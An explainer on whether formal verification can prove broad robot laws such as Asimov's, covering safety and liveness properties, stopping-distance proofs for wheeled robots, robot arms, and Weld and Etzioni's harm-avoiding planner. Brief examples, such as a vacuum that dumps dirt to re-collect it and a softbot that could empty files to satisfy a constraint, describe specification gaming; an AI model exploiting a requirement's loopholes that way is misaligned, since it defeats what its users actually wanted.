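# Can formal verification prove that robots obey broad laws such as "do not harm a human"?

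## What a safety proof says and what Asimov's laws ask

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a written requirement. Computer scientists developed it for programs because tests sample only some of a program's possible runs, while a proof covers all of them. Robotics researchers have since used it to prove narrow properties, for instance that a ground vehicle keeps its distance from obstacles. It is much harder to say whether it could ever prove something as broad as "do not harm a human". Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni worked on that question in 1994, when they tried to build a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics into a planning program.

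*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ (phi), then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ (psi). The assumptions are a formal statement of what the proof takes for granted about the world, the people in it and the sensors. The requirements are a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. The theorem also depends on a model of the system, which this general form doesn't mention. Mathematical reasoning applies only to a description of a machine, so the theorem is about the model and holds for the physical machine only as far as the machine matches it.

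For example, suppose a delivery cart and one person move in turns in a hospital corridor of twenty cells. On its turn, the cart rolls into the cell ahead if its sensor shows that cell is free, and otherwise waits. On their turn, the person may stand still, step into a neighbouring cell, or enter or leave through a side door. These rules are the model. The requirement ψ is that the cart and the person never occupy the same cell. The assumption φ is that the sensor reading is always correct and that the person never steps into the cart's cell.

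The proof is short. Start the two in different cells. The person's turn cannot bring them together, since φ excludes the only step that would do it. The cart's turn cannot either, since the cart enters a cell only on a reading of "free", and by φ that reading is correct. So ψ holds after any number of turns. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, extended this pattern of argument to programs in which several processes run at once: show that the starting state is legitimate, then show that every step from a legitimate state leads to another. (One assumption has slipped into the cart's model without appearing in φ. People in real corridors do not take turns with carts.)

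### Searching, proving and kinds of requirement

In theorem proving, a computer checks each logical step from the description of the system to the requirement. The argument about the cart works for a corridor of any length, but somebody had to find it. Model checking replaces the argument with a search. The cart has 20 possible positions, the person has 21 (counting "outside"), and either can be next to move, which makes at most 840 states. A program can visit every reachable state and check whether the cart and the person share a cell. If they do, it can print the run that led there. The drawback is that the number of states grows quickly, and adding a second person raises the maximum to 26,460. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe the two methods in symbols. With letters changed to match the ones here, theorem proving establishes ⊢ S ⇒ ψ, meaning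 that the requirement follows from a logical description S of the system. Model checking establishes M ⊨ ψ, meaning that the requirement holds in every execution of a model M.

Roboticists have mostly preferred model checking to theorem proving. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues surveyed 63 papers from 2007 to 2018 in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019). Their table of tools lists 32 uses of model checkers and three of theorem provers.

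Lamport also named two logical kinds of requirement. A safety property states that something will not happen, such as the cart and the person sharing a cell. A finite run can refute it, because nothing that happens after a collision can undo the violation. A liveness property states that something must happen, such as the cart reaching the ward. No finite run can refute that, because a cart that has waited for an hour may still arrive. Lamport later described safety as what a program may do and liveness as what it must eventually do. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining liveness*, showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The logical term "safety" is broader than the everyday word, so "the cart never enters the kitchen" is a safety property even if the kitchen is harmless.

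The difference matters because a cart with a flat battery satisfies ψ. Luckcuck and colleagues mention the practical trade-off between making a robot safe and keeping it usable. Ruling out the idle cart requires a liveness property. To prove it, the assumption φ must also include that the cell ahead will eventually be free on one of the cart's turns.

Requirements also differ in scope. "Never share a cell with a person" is a component property, which means it applies to one part or function of the robot, in this case its driving. The cart could satisfy it and still deliver the wrong medicine or park across a fire exit. "Never harm a human" is a global property because it constrains everything the system does in all its tasks.

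### What each Law demands

Asimov's Laws are global properties, and he did not write them to be formally proved. All three first appeared together in "Runaround", a short story in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*.

- **First Law:** a robot may not "injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
- **Second Law:** a robot "must obey the orders given it by human beings", unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
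- **Third Law:** a robot "must protect its own existence", provided that doing so conflicts with neither of the other Laws.

In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article from 1993 and 1994, Clarke calls the Laws primarily a literary device, with enough apparent inconsistency, ambiguity and uncertainty to supply the conflicts for many stories. That is a good reason not to install them in a product. They are still useful as a test of verification because they combine in a few lines several demands that engineers would normally separate.

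The First Law's opening prohibition, "do not injure", is a safety property, and the robot with the flat battery obeys it. The inaction clause adds a duty to prevent harm, including harm the robot had no part in, so a robot that does nothing can violate it. To express this duty, φ has to cover hazards to people such as stoves, staircases and allergies, as well as the robot's own wheels and sensors.

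This duty is also hard to classify logically. A duty to rescue looks like a liveness property, but liveness requires only that the rescue happen eventually, which may be too late. Adding a deadline (raise the alarm within ten seconds of a fall) makes the requirement a safety property, because a finite run can show that the deadline was missed. The word "allow" also presumably covers only harm that the robot could have prevented. Checking this requires comparing what happened with what would have happened had the robot acted, so even a complete recording of events is not enough.

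The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. Users give these orders after the robot has been designed, so a proof would have to cover every order that anyone might give. For each order, the robot must determine whether carrying it out would injure someone or leave someone to come to harm, so a robot that cannot forecast harm cannot apply the Second Law either. The Third Law, self-preservation, is the most ordinary requirement on its own, since engineers already design machines to avoid wrecking themselves. But it applies only when self-preservation doesn't conflict with the first two laws, so it depends on both.

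The exceptions also put the Laws in a strict order. As written, they never let a robot injure a human to obey an order, or disobey an order to protect itself, however expensive the robot is. Speedy, the robot in "Runaround", is designed differently. It was expensive, so its makers strengthened the Third Law. Its order to fetch selenium was given casually, so the Second Law has only a weak effect. Speedy runs in circles at the distance from the selenium pool where the two Laws balance. A model checker would report this loop as a counterexample to the liveness property that the robot eventually carries out its order. Speedy's brain weighs its duties against each other instead of ranking them, so a proof about a robot that ranks them would not apply to Speedy.

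### How a verified robot can still behave badly

Russell and colleagues distinguish verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). They describe two ways a verified agent can fail to be beneficial, and this could happen even if somebody proved a theorem with one of the Laws as its ψ.

The environment assumption φ may be false, for example if the cart's sensor misses someone in a dark coat or a child runs into the cart from the side. The theorem is still mathematically true, but it doesn't apply to this corridor. This is less of a problem for conventional software. Russell and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program on which a computer's other software depends) that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. Such software runs on a machine whose model is fixed and known, whereas a robot's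 designers know its surroundings only in part. One option is to prove the weaker claim that the robot acts correctly given the knowledge it has.

Asimov had already identified the problem with that requirement. In his novel *The Naked Sun*, the detective Elijah Baley rewords the First Law so that it covers only harm the robot knows about. He then points out that a clever criminal could divide a murder among several robots, none of which could recognise where its own task would lead. The murder could succeed even though every robot obeyed the reworded law.

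The requirement ψ may also be wrong. Russell and colleagues borrow an example from the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own dirt container. It will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. A proof that the robot meets its requirement could be sound, with true assumptions and bug-free code, but the designer wrote a requirement about dirt collected when the owner wanted a clean floor.

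The two faults can combine. If the cart's sensor jams on "occupied", φ is false, but ψ still holds because a cart that never moves never enters a person's cell. The medicine does not arrive. If the sensor had worked, people might not have noticed that ψ did not mention delivery.

Russell and colleagues think ψ itself cannot be proved right. Proving that satisfying ψ leads to desirable behaviour would require a separate formal definition of "desirable", and there isn't one. If somebody wrote such a definition, ψ′, a computer could check whether ψ implies ψ′, but the same question would arise about whether ψ′ captures what people want. At some point a person has to read a formula and judge whether it does. Russell and colleagues add that, as is often observed in software verification, writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

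Even specialists are not very good at that judgement. Dennis and Fisher, who have worked on verifiable ethical reasoning for years, report a case from their own research in which software controlled a smart home and followed the principle of double effect. Under this doctrine from Catholic theology, a bad consequence may never be the means to a good one, among other conditions. The developers described a fire in the dark. They scored people being safe at +10 and the lights being on at −1, for the resources used, and specified that people could leave only if they could see.

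The house would not evacuate. The lights were both a slightly bad consequence and the means of escape, so the rule forbade them even though the total was +9. Each line of the description looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people asked to approve it would have missed the problem. Even the developers could not agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the resource use as a side effect of the lights being on, which would remove it from the causal chain.

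They also checked the house against a second, plainer requirement, that it always choose to evacuate in a fire, day or night. This kind of check is probably the best anyone can do with a doubtful ψ, and it catches conflicts between two written requirements, but not anything that nobody thought to write down. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion to the paper by Russell and colleagues, reports a more general worry among long-term safety researchers that seemingly any explicit ethical rulebook is incomplete and so open to perverse interpretations, particularly outside the setting it was written for. Nobody has proved this, but the vacuum cleaner, which had only one job, and the smart home, which had only about ten variables, both went wrong.

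The theorem works fairly well for "do not collide". The requirement ψ is a statement about positions and distances, which an engineer can read and judge, and the assumptions φ can be mostly limited to sensors, brakes and the movement of nearby objects. "Do not harm" replaces distance with harm, which has no agreed formula. The assumptions must then cover everything that can hurt a person, and the model and proof must cover the whole robot instead of just its driving function.

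## Proving that a robot will not hit anyone

The hospital cart in the previous section moved from cell to cell and took turns with people. Real robots move continuously, and the people around them keep walking while the robot's computer is computing its next move. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) proves a collision requirement for wheeled robots under these more realistic conditions. The physics is school-level and the result is a distance that an engineer can calculate for a particular machine, so readers can follow the whole argument from the model to the theorem.

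### Joining motion and decisions

A robot's computer reads the sensors and chooses an acceleration and a curve, which the robot follows until the next reading. A hybrid model represents the computer's decisions as steps of a program and the motion between them with differential equations for how fast the position and speed change. A model of the program alone could not show that a decision that seemed safe when it was made leads to a collision a tenth of a second later.

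Mitsch and colleagues model the motion of a robot and an obstacle, such as a person, as a loop. In each round, the obstacle can move in any direction at any speed up to a maximum V. The robot can brake at full strength (b), stay where it is if it is already standing still, or accelerate at its maximum (A) along a new curve, but only if the nearest obstacle is far enough away. Both then move for at most a time ε (epsilon) before the next round begins. The time ε covers every delay between one decision and the next, including sensing and computing. The proof needs an upper limit on this time because otherwise the controller might never run again.

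The model deliberately leaves open which curve the robot takes and where the obstacle goes, so the proof has to cover every possibility, including a person who reverses direction instantly. This also makes the theorem more useful, because it applies to any steering software that accelerates only when the distance test allows it. Mitsch and colleagues call the set of safe choices a "safety net" underneath the control algorithm.

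The theorem is a formula of differential dynamic logic with the form φ → [α]ψ, which means that if φ is true at the start, then ψ is true after every possible run of the program α. A run may stop at any moment, so this covers every moment along the way. The program α is the model, and it also contains part of the environment assumption. The speed limit V on people is a line of the program, so anyone looking for the assumptions has to read α as well as φ.

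The requirement ψ is that the robot's distance to the obstacle is greater than zero whenever the robot is moving. This is passive safety, which guarantees that the robot is standing still if a collision occurs. Nobody could prove that a robot among people will never be in a collision, because someone can always walk into it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore try to rule out only the collisions for which the robot is to blame. Responsibility-sensitive safety applies the same idea to cars.

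### The stopping distance

Suppose the robot and a person are moving straight towards each other, the robot at speed v and the person walking at speed V. Before the controller allows one more cycle of acceleration, there must be enough room between them for the worst case.

During that cycle the robot covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε. Braking from there takes a time of (v + Aε)/b and covers (v + Aε)²/(2b). The person keeps walking the whole time, and covers V multiplied by ε + (v + Aε)/b. Adding the three distances and rearranging gives the condition in the paper:

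distance > v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

The first two terms give the distance needed if the robot brakes immediately. The last term is the extra distance needed if it accelerates for one more cycle before braking.

If v = 1 m/s, V = 1.6 m/s (a brisk walk), A = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the robot travels 0.105 m while accelerating to 1.1 m/s and another 0.3025 m while braking. This takes 0.65 s, during which the person covers 1.04 m. Together they cover about 1.45 m.

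Most of that distance allows for the person's movement. If V were zero, 0.41 m would be enough. The distance rises to 3.19 m if the robot's control cycle is 0.5 s, and to 2.63 m if its braking is half as strong, perhaps because the floor is wet.

The term for the delay came from the proof. The model is inspired by the dynamic window algorithm, a method for avoiding obstacles that Fox, Burgard and Thrun published in 1997. Their rule allows only speeds at which the robot can stop before the nearest obstacle, but Mitsch and colleagues point out that it neglects the robot's reaction time. In the example, the robot needs 0.25 m to brake for a stationary obstacle, or 0.41 m with the delay included.

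The derivation covers only a head-on approach in a straight line, but the robot in the model drives along arcs and the person may come from any side. The formula is therefore only a well-founded guess until someone proves that it is sufficient for those cases too. To keep the arithmetic manageable, Mitsch and colleagues measure the gap along two fixed axes and require the larger of the two measurements to exceed the distance given by the formula. This puts a square around the robot instead of a circle, which is more cautious. In the example, a person standing diagonally from the robot may have to be 2.05 m away before the robot can accelerate.

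The theorem also requires the braking strength b and the cycle time ε to be greater than zero, while A and V may be zero. The robot must start at rest, with some space between it and the obstacle, and must not be spinning on the spot. In the basic version, it drives only forwards and uses only full acceleration or full braking. The model treats the robot as a point and enlarges the obstacles to compensate, so the distance in the formula is the gap between the robot's edge and the person.

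### Why one round is enough

A robot may go through millions of rounds, so the proof can't follow them one at a time. Like the proof about the corridor cart, it relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every round leaves true. The cart's invariant was the same as its requirement. For a robot with momentum, "the distance is greater than zero" will not do. A robot travelling at full speed one centimetre from a wall satisfies it and is about to crash. The invariant has to be stronger than the requirement:

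if v ≠ 0, then distance > v²/(2b) + Vv/b

In words, a moving robot always has room to stop, even if the person keeps coming. The prover checks that this condition holds at the start (it does, since the robot is at rest), that it implies ψ, and that each round of the loop preserves it.

The example shows how the invariant is preserved. At 1 m/s, the invariant requires a gap of 1.05 m. Suppose the gap is just over 1.4475 m, so the robot may accelerate. After 0.1 s, the robot has come 0.105 m closer and the person 0.16 m, which leaves just over 1.1825 m. The robot is now moving at 1.1 m/s, which requires a gap of exactly 1.1825 m, so the invariant still holds. If the gap had been 1.2 m at the start, the robot would have failed the distance test and had to brake. Braking is always available because the invariant guarantees enough room for it.

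This step is harder when the robot moves along a curve. The obvious way to describe motion along an arc uses sines and cosines, and no algorithm can decide every question in the resulting arithmetic. Mitsch and colleagues avoid this problem by storing the robot's direction as a pair of numbers that change over time. They then don't have to solve the equations of motion. They only have to show that the robot stays inside a square around its previous position and that the person stays inside another square that grows at speed V.

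### Leaving other people room to stop

Passive safety would allow a robot, for example, to pull out in front of a cyclist and stop dead, because a collision does not count against a stationary robot. In the preprint of the paper, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) write that passive safety allows the robot "to go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places".

Passive friendly safety, which Maček and colleagues defined in 2009, removes this loophole by requiring the robot to also leave the obstacle enough room to stop. If the obstacle needs a time τ (tau) to react and can then brake at a rate of at least b_o, the formula gains two terms, V²/(2b_o) + τV. If the person in the example takes half a second to notice the robot and then slows down at 2 m/s², these terms add 1.44 m, which roughly doubles the required distance to 2.89 m.

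The proof now also has to cover the obstacle's side. Mitsch and colleagues show that the robot keeps the larger distance whenever it is driving, and that from this distance the obstacle can stop in at least one way without a collision. They don't let the obstacle steer, since other road users shouldn't have to change lanes because of the robot. The theorem guarantees only that the obstacle can stop, so a person who sees the robot and keeps walking will still hit it.

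The stronger guarantee also needs stronger assumptions. A maximum reaction time is much harder to defend than a maximum walking speed, because people may be looking at their phones.

Mitsch and colleagues proved four requirements in all. The last column of this table uses the values from the example.

| Requirement | What the robot guarantees | What the proof assumes about obstacles | Distance needed |
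|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle | They never move | 0.41 m |
| Passive safety | It never touches one while moving | Their speed is at most V | 1.45 m |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves them room to stop | They also react and brake within known limits | 2.89 m |
| Passive orientation safety | It is passively safe towards obstacles in its field of view | Their speed is at most V, and those outside its view keep clear | 1.45 m |

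Passive orientation safety is for robots that cannot see behind them. Such a robot must always be able to stop within the area it can see, because something may be standing just beyond the edge. It isn't responsible for anyone who runs into it from behind. That exemption makes sense for vehicles in lanes but is less convincing in a hospital corridor, where people have no particular reason to stay out of a robot's blind spot.

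This caution limits the robot's speed, and the preprint calculates the limits for several designs. One robot accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.05 s. With 1.25 m of clearance, as in a corridor, it may drive at up to 1.48 m/s if nothing else moves, and 0.77 m/s if people may move at 1 m/s. With 0.25 m of clearance, as in a doorway, the limits are 0.61 m/s and 0.12 m/s. A more powerful robot with a slower control cycle (0.1 s), among people who may move at 2 m/s, has a limit of zero in the doorway, so it is provably safe there only because it may not drive through.

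### What the proof took

Mitsch and colleagues carried out the proofs in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, and in its predecessor, KeYmaera. For passive safety, they wrote a 12-line script, mostly hints about invariants. KeYmaera X expanded it into 51,956 internal steps and checked them in 268 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor. The script for passive friendly safety was 45 lines long. In the preprint, Mitsch and colleagues report that 85% of the proof steps in KeYmaera were automatic and that most of the rest were simple arithmetic.

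These figures make the work look easier than it was. Somebody had to write the model, guess the right distance and find the invariant before writing the 12-line script, and neither version of the paper reports how many hours that took. Mitsch and colleagues describe the invariants as the most important insight in all the proofs. The 2017 paper also builds on an analysis that three of its four authors published in 2013.

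There is good reason to trust the result as mathematics. KeYmaera X accepts a proof only if a small core program can justify it from the axioms of the logic, and researchers have verified the logic itself in two other provers, Isabelle and Coq. However, the theorem also depends on the correctness of external tools that settle questions about inequalities between real numbers, which took 229 of the 268 seconds. Adding detail to a model makes this arithmetic take longer, and the authors sometimes had to simplify it by hand.

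People still need to read a theorem carefully even when a computer has checked its proof. The preprint's starting conditions for static safety omit the requirement that the robot begin some distance from the obstacle, so the claim as printed is false for a robot that starts out touching a wall. The journal version includes this condition.

Mitsch and colleagues also extended the passive safety theorem to sensor errors and brake weakening within known limits, and to people who change direction between the robot's decisions. These extensions mostly add a margin to the same formula. For example, a robot that knows its position only to within 10 cm must keep an extra 10 cm away.

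### Robot arms within reach of people

A wheeled robot can usually keep its distance from people, but an arm at a workbench often can't, since the person working with it is within reach all day. An arm is also harder to describe, because any of its links can hit someone, so a single position isn't enough, and the speed of the hand depends on the angles and speeds of all the joints.

Reachable sets extend the ground robot's argument to machines like this. A reachable set contains every position something could occupy within a given time through its permitted movements. The stopping-distance formula is a simple case. In 0.65 s, the robot in the example can reach points up to 0.41 m away and the person can reach points up to 1.04 m away, so their reachable sets cannot overlap if the two start more than 1.45 m apart. An arm's reachable set is an irregular volume that changes with the arm's pose,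 so software has to enclose it in simpler shapes and recalculate them for each short movement. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich works on such methods.

The argument is again by induction. The arm starts a short movement only if that movement, followed by a complete stop, stays clear of everywhere the person could be by then. If the next movement fails the check, the arm carries out the stop it has already checked. Enclosing shapes that are too large make the arm stop when there is no danger, but they don't make it unsafe.

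Formal verification has also found faults in robot arms. Symbolaris' *Case Study*, a page on the KeYmaera project's website, describes how researchers proved that a surgical robot's control algorithm was in general unsafe and identified exactly what could go wrong. They then designed a replacement that gives the surgeon directional force feedback, and produced a machine-checked proof that it is safe for all possible inputs. "Safe" can't mean "never touches a person" here, because surgery requires contact with the patient.

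If contact is likely or necessary when people and robot arms share a task, the requirement has to limit how hard the contact is. One natural quantity to limit is kinetic energy, mv²/2. A part of an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg has 2 joules at 1 m/s and half a joule at 0.5 m/s, so halving the speed removes three quarters of the energy. The requirement also needs a limit on force or pressure, because an arm that slowly presses someone's hand against a table can crush it with very little kinetic energy.

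The current edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, dates from 2025. For collaborative use, it allows either keeping enough separation for the arm to stop in time or limiting the force of contact. Complying with the standard is not a formal proof, but either approach can supply a requirement ψ to prove.

Given correct masses and speeds, a proof can establish that an arm never touches anyone with more than half a joule of energy, but not that half a joule is harmless. That depends on which part of the body the arm touches and whether it is holding a sponge or a knife, so the limit has to come from outside the proof. An engineer who requires the robot to stay separated from people can leave injuries out of the formula, but one who allows limited contact has to include a number in ψ that reflects a judgement about what hurts people.

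For some tasks, limiting a robot's force is not enough. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, discusses rehabilitation robots that hold a patient upright during therapy. The robot must prevent a fall but otherwise not interfere, because too much help makes the therapy less useful. A force limit would stop the robot from pushing too hard, but not from letting the patient fall.

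### Safe and in the way

Like the idle hospital cart, a robot that never moves meets all of these safety requirements, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved liveness properties. They showed that on an empty straight lane, the robot can reach a waypoint and stop there. The preprint adds a deadline. If the robot has the acceleration, brakes and control cycle of the earlier example, the edge of the target area is 10 m away, and the robot may approach it at 1 m/s, it can meet any deadline longer than 11.6 s, provided the target area is large enough to stop in. The proof shows that the robot meets the deadline whichever of the allowed choices its controller makes.

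Proving that a robot can get past other people is harder. Mitsch and colleagues also proved that a robot can cross an intersection while an obstacle crosses its path, but only by assuming that the obstacle never drops below some minimum speed. Otherwise the obstacle could stop in the middle and block the robot forever. The proof script is 234 lines long, compared with 12 for passive safety. It shows that the robot has a way to get through, but not that the robot will always take it.

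The article on human-robot interaction makes a similar point about cars. A requirement of "no collisions" is not enough for merging onto a motorway, because the safest course is to wait until no other vehicles are nearby, which could take all day on a busy road.

These liveness theorems cover only the robot's progress. The intersection proof assumes that the person will not block the robot, but it doesn't require the robot to keep out of the person's way. Suppose the hospital cart stops in a doorway with a flat battery. Its speed is zero, so it satisfies passive safety even if people walk into it. If it kept the required distance until it stopped, it also satisfies passive friendly safety, because everyone approaching had room to stop. But during a fire, the people behind it would be unable to get out.

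## Weld and Etzioni's safe planner

The proofs about wheeled robots rule out one kind of accident, and somebody had to find the right distance and invariant before a computer could check them. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) wanted a more general method. Their agent plans how to carry out whatever order its user gives, and should cause no harm in doing so. The agent may be a robot or a "softbot", a software robot.

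Weld and Etzioni begin with two orders that go wrong. A construction robot told to fill a pothole mends the road but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and a patch of oil where heavy traffic has to pass. A softbot told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape. Both agents carried out their orders, but, as with the robot vacuum cleaner, the orders left out most of what the people giving them cared about.

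Weld and Etzioni ask how to formalise harm, how an agent can avoid harmful actions without too much computation, how it should resolve conflicts between its goal and avoiding harm, and when it should stop a human from harming herself. They answer the first three questions with a planning program and say much less about the last.

### Why not utilities, proofs or careful engineering

Weld and Etzioni wanted an agent that accepts any plan that reaches the goal and breaks no constraint. They preferred this to giving the agent a utility function, which ranks the possible states of the world from better to worse. An agent with a utility function looks for the best plan, and in the worst case it has to examine every plan to find it. They concede that constraints can express less than utility functions. For example, a constraint can forbid breaking vases, but it can't express that one broken vase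 is better than two.

Another option, close to formal verification, was to have the agent use a general temporal logic to prove that each action is harmless before taking it. Weld and Etzioni call this elegant but computationally intractable. Planners that could handle goals with conditions about time did exist, but seemed too slow.

The last option was a reactive agent, which responds directly to its situation without planning. Its designers would have to engineer its interactions with the world separately for every goal, and again for every user with a different idea of harm.

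Weld and Etzioni limited what the agent can express about harm so that checking for harm takes little computation. They built on classical planning, in which a program has a list of facts about the starting state, a description of what each action requires and changes, and a goal. The program searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal.

### Protecting what is true at the start

The user protects a condition by writing dont-disturb in front of it. The constraint for the softbot is

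dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The sign ∨ means "or" and f stands for any file, so the formula means that every file must have a copy on tape or still exist.

The formal definition compares each later state with the starting state. Let W₀ be the description of the world at the start and Wⱼ the description after the agent's j-th action. Let C be the protected condition, and let θ (theta) be a choice of particular objects for its variables, such as paper.tex for f. A sequence of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ,

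if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

where ⊨ means "entails". This is a safety property in the logical sense. If paper.tex exists at the start, the condition is true of it and must stay true after every action.

The agent doesn't have to fix existing violations of a constraint. Weld and Etzioni give the example of a constraint that all of Gore's files be protected from readers. If his .plan file is already readable when the agent gets its order, the agent may leave it that way, but it must not expose the others.

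This choice of reference point solves a problem with the usual kind of behavioural constraint, which requires a condition to be true over some period. A user could demand that all of Gore's files be private and that his .plan file be public, and no agent could comply. Some conflicts are harder to spot, and no algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether a set of demands can all be true together, because this is the satisfiability problem of first-order logic, which is undecidable.

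Dont-disturb constraints cannot conflict, because they protect only statements that are true in W₀, and statements that are true in the same state cannot contradict one another. An agent can satisfy any set of them by doing nothing.

The agent may still be unable to do anything useful. Suppose the user writes both dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)), where ¬ means "not". The two constraints are consistent, but together they forbid the agent to change whether P is true of anything. Weld and Etzioni make this point with a single constraint, dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), where ∧ means "and". By their own definition, that constraint forbids nothing, because a contradiction is never true at the start, so it has to be split in two to have the effect they describe. A user who rules out enough changes this way gets an agent that is as little use as the hospital cart with the flat battery.

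The reference point also has a moral drawback. If a stove is already burning next to a curtain when the agent gets its order, the agent has no duty to turn it off.

### Deleting paper.tex

Before the softbot's planner adds an action, such as the command "rm paper.tex", which deletes that file, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. This violation test returns "false" if the effect and constraint can't conflict and "true" if they always do. Otherwise it returns the condition under which they conflict.

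The effect here is ¬isa(paper.tex, file), which makes the second half of the constraint false for paper.tex. The constraint then holds only if the first half is true. The test returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), so deletion breaks the constraint if the tape holds no copy. Since the result isn't "false", the planner has to try one of four repairs.

The planner can *disavow* the effect if it was already true at the start. This works for a scratch file that the softbot created, because that file didn't exist at the start either, but not for paper.tex, which did.

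The planner can *confront* the effect if the action causes it only under some condition. For example, renaming a file may destroy another file, but only if one with the new name already exists, so the planner can add a subgoal that no such file exists at the time of renaming. Deletion has no such condition, so the planner can't use this repair either.

The planner can *evade* the conflict by making sure that the condition returned by the test is false after the action. It works backwards through the action to find what must be true beforehand. Deleting a file from disk doesn't change the tape, so the tape must already hold a copy. The planner adds "copy paper.tex to tape" as a subgoal, so the plan is now to copy the file and then delete it.

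If the planner doesn't evade the conflict, it must *refuse* to add the action and look for another way to free up space. If every way of reaching the goal breaks a constraint, the agent should refuse the order.

The reasoning follows the same pattern as the corridor cart proof, but the planner has to repeat it for each new plan, while the cart's designers had to prove their theorem only once.

As printed, though, the rule for disavowing an effect permits too much. Suppose the softbot has copied paper.tex to tape and deleted the original, and now wants to wipe the tape for another backup. Wiping has the effect ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex). Because this was already true at the start, when the tape held no copy, the rule lets the planner add the action, which destroys the only remaining copy. The definition of dont-disturb forbids this plan. To match the definition, the planner should disavow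 an effect only if the whole protected condition, not just one half of it, was already false at the start.

Even with this correction, the constraint has a loophole. A softbot could free disk space by reducing every file to zero bytes, and every file would still exist. The user wanted to keep the contents of the documents, but the constraint requires only that the files exist.

### What the tests cost

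The time for each violation test grows at most in proportion to e × c, where e is the number of elementary facts in the action's effects and c is the number of elementary statements in the constraint after conversion to a standard form. Deleting one file under the tape constraint takes about two comparisons. An action with 20 effects and a constraint with 500 statements would take about 10,000 comparisons, which is still trivial for a computer.

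Most of the repairs also take little computation. Refusing takes constant time, disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the starting description, and confronting takes time proportional to the size of the condition on the effect. Evading takes as long as working backwards through the action.

None of this limits the total planning time, which also depends on how many partial plans the planner tries before it finds one that works. Refusing an action removes a branch from the search, which may make planning faster, but it may also remove all the short plans, so the planner has to search much deeper or never stops. Evading and confronting add subgoals, which need further actions, each with its own tests. If the tape is full, for instance, the softbot first has to free one up. Weld and Etzioni promise to *detect* potential harm in polynomial time, which the O(ec) result supports, but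 they don't promise to find a safe plan in polynomial time.

A smaller drawback is that the test may report a conflict that need not occur if an effect mentions an object the planner hasn't chosen yet. The planner may then miss some safe plans. Weld and Etzioni believe that avoiding this would take exponential time in the worst case.

Later planners address the search problem directly. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies conditions that must stay false throughout a plan. A dont-disturb constraint has this form once the conditions that are true at the start are known. The planner learns from its failures which states lead inevitably to the forbidden condition, so it can abandon a failing plan earlier. In a large experiment, these techniques often did better than only discarding states in which the forbidden condition held.

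### Cleaning up afterwards

Many useful actions disturb something temporarily. A softbot that searches old mail may have to uncompress the files first, and a dont-disturb constraint on compressed files would forbid this. The weaker constraint restore(compressed(f)) allows it as long as the files are compressed again when the plan ends. For a plan with n actions and a goal G, the definition is

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

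The constraint applies only to the final state Wₙ, and the goal can override it. If the user orders the softbot to uncompress a file, the goal entails that the file will not be compressed, so the softbot leaves it uncompressed. If the user orders it to print a compressed file, the softbot uncompresses the file, prints it and compresses it again.

Weld and Etzioni therefore rank dont-disturb above the user's orders and restore below them. They intend dont-disturb for conditions so hazardous that the agent should never cause them, so it outranks orders just as the First Law outranks the Second. Restore covers tidiness, which is only a background preference. A user who gives an order that can't be carried out tidily presumably cares more about the result.

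The planner works in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring tidiness. It then checks the plan's actions for effects that break a restore constraint and adds a cleanup goal for each one. If it can't achieve a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and tries the next. Cleaning up can make a new mess, so the planner checks the cleanup actions too. For example, if wiping a kitchen counter would drop crumbs on a clean floor, it may plan to sweep the floor or to catch the crumbs as they fall.

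This procedure can fail even if a tidy plan exists. Suppose a robot has to fetch something from a locked drawer and can either use the key or force the lock. If the planner chooses force in the first phase, the second phase cannot repair the lock. The planner could reconsider its choice, but in the worst case it would have to search every way of achieving the goal.

Weld and Etzioni report that the problem didn't come up in the cases they investigated. Most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible, partly because people have arranged these environments to be easy to tidy, for example by installing dishwashers. Injuries to people, however, are among the least reversible effects a robot can have. Weld and Etzioni also conjecture, but don't prove, that planners can usually achieve cleanup goals one after another, in any order, without undoing earlier ones. If that is right, tidying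 adds work only in proportion to the length of the original plan.

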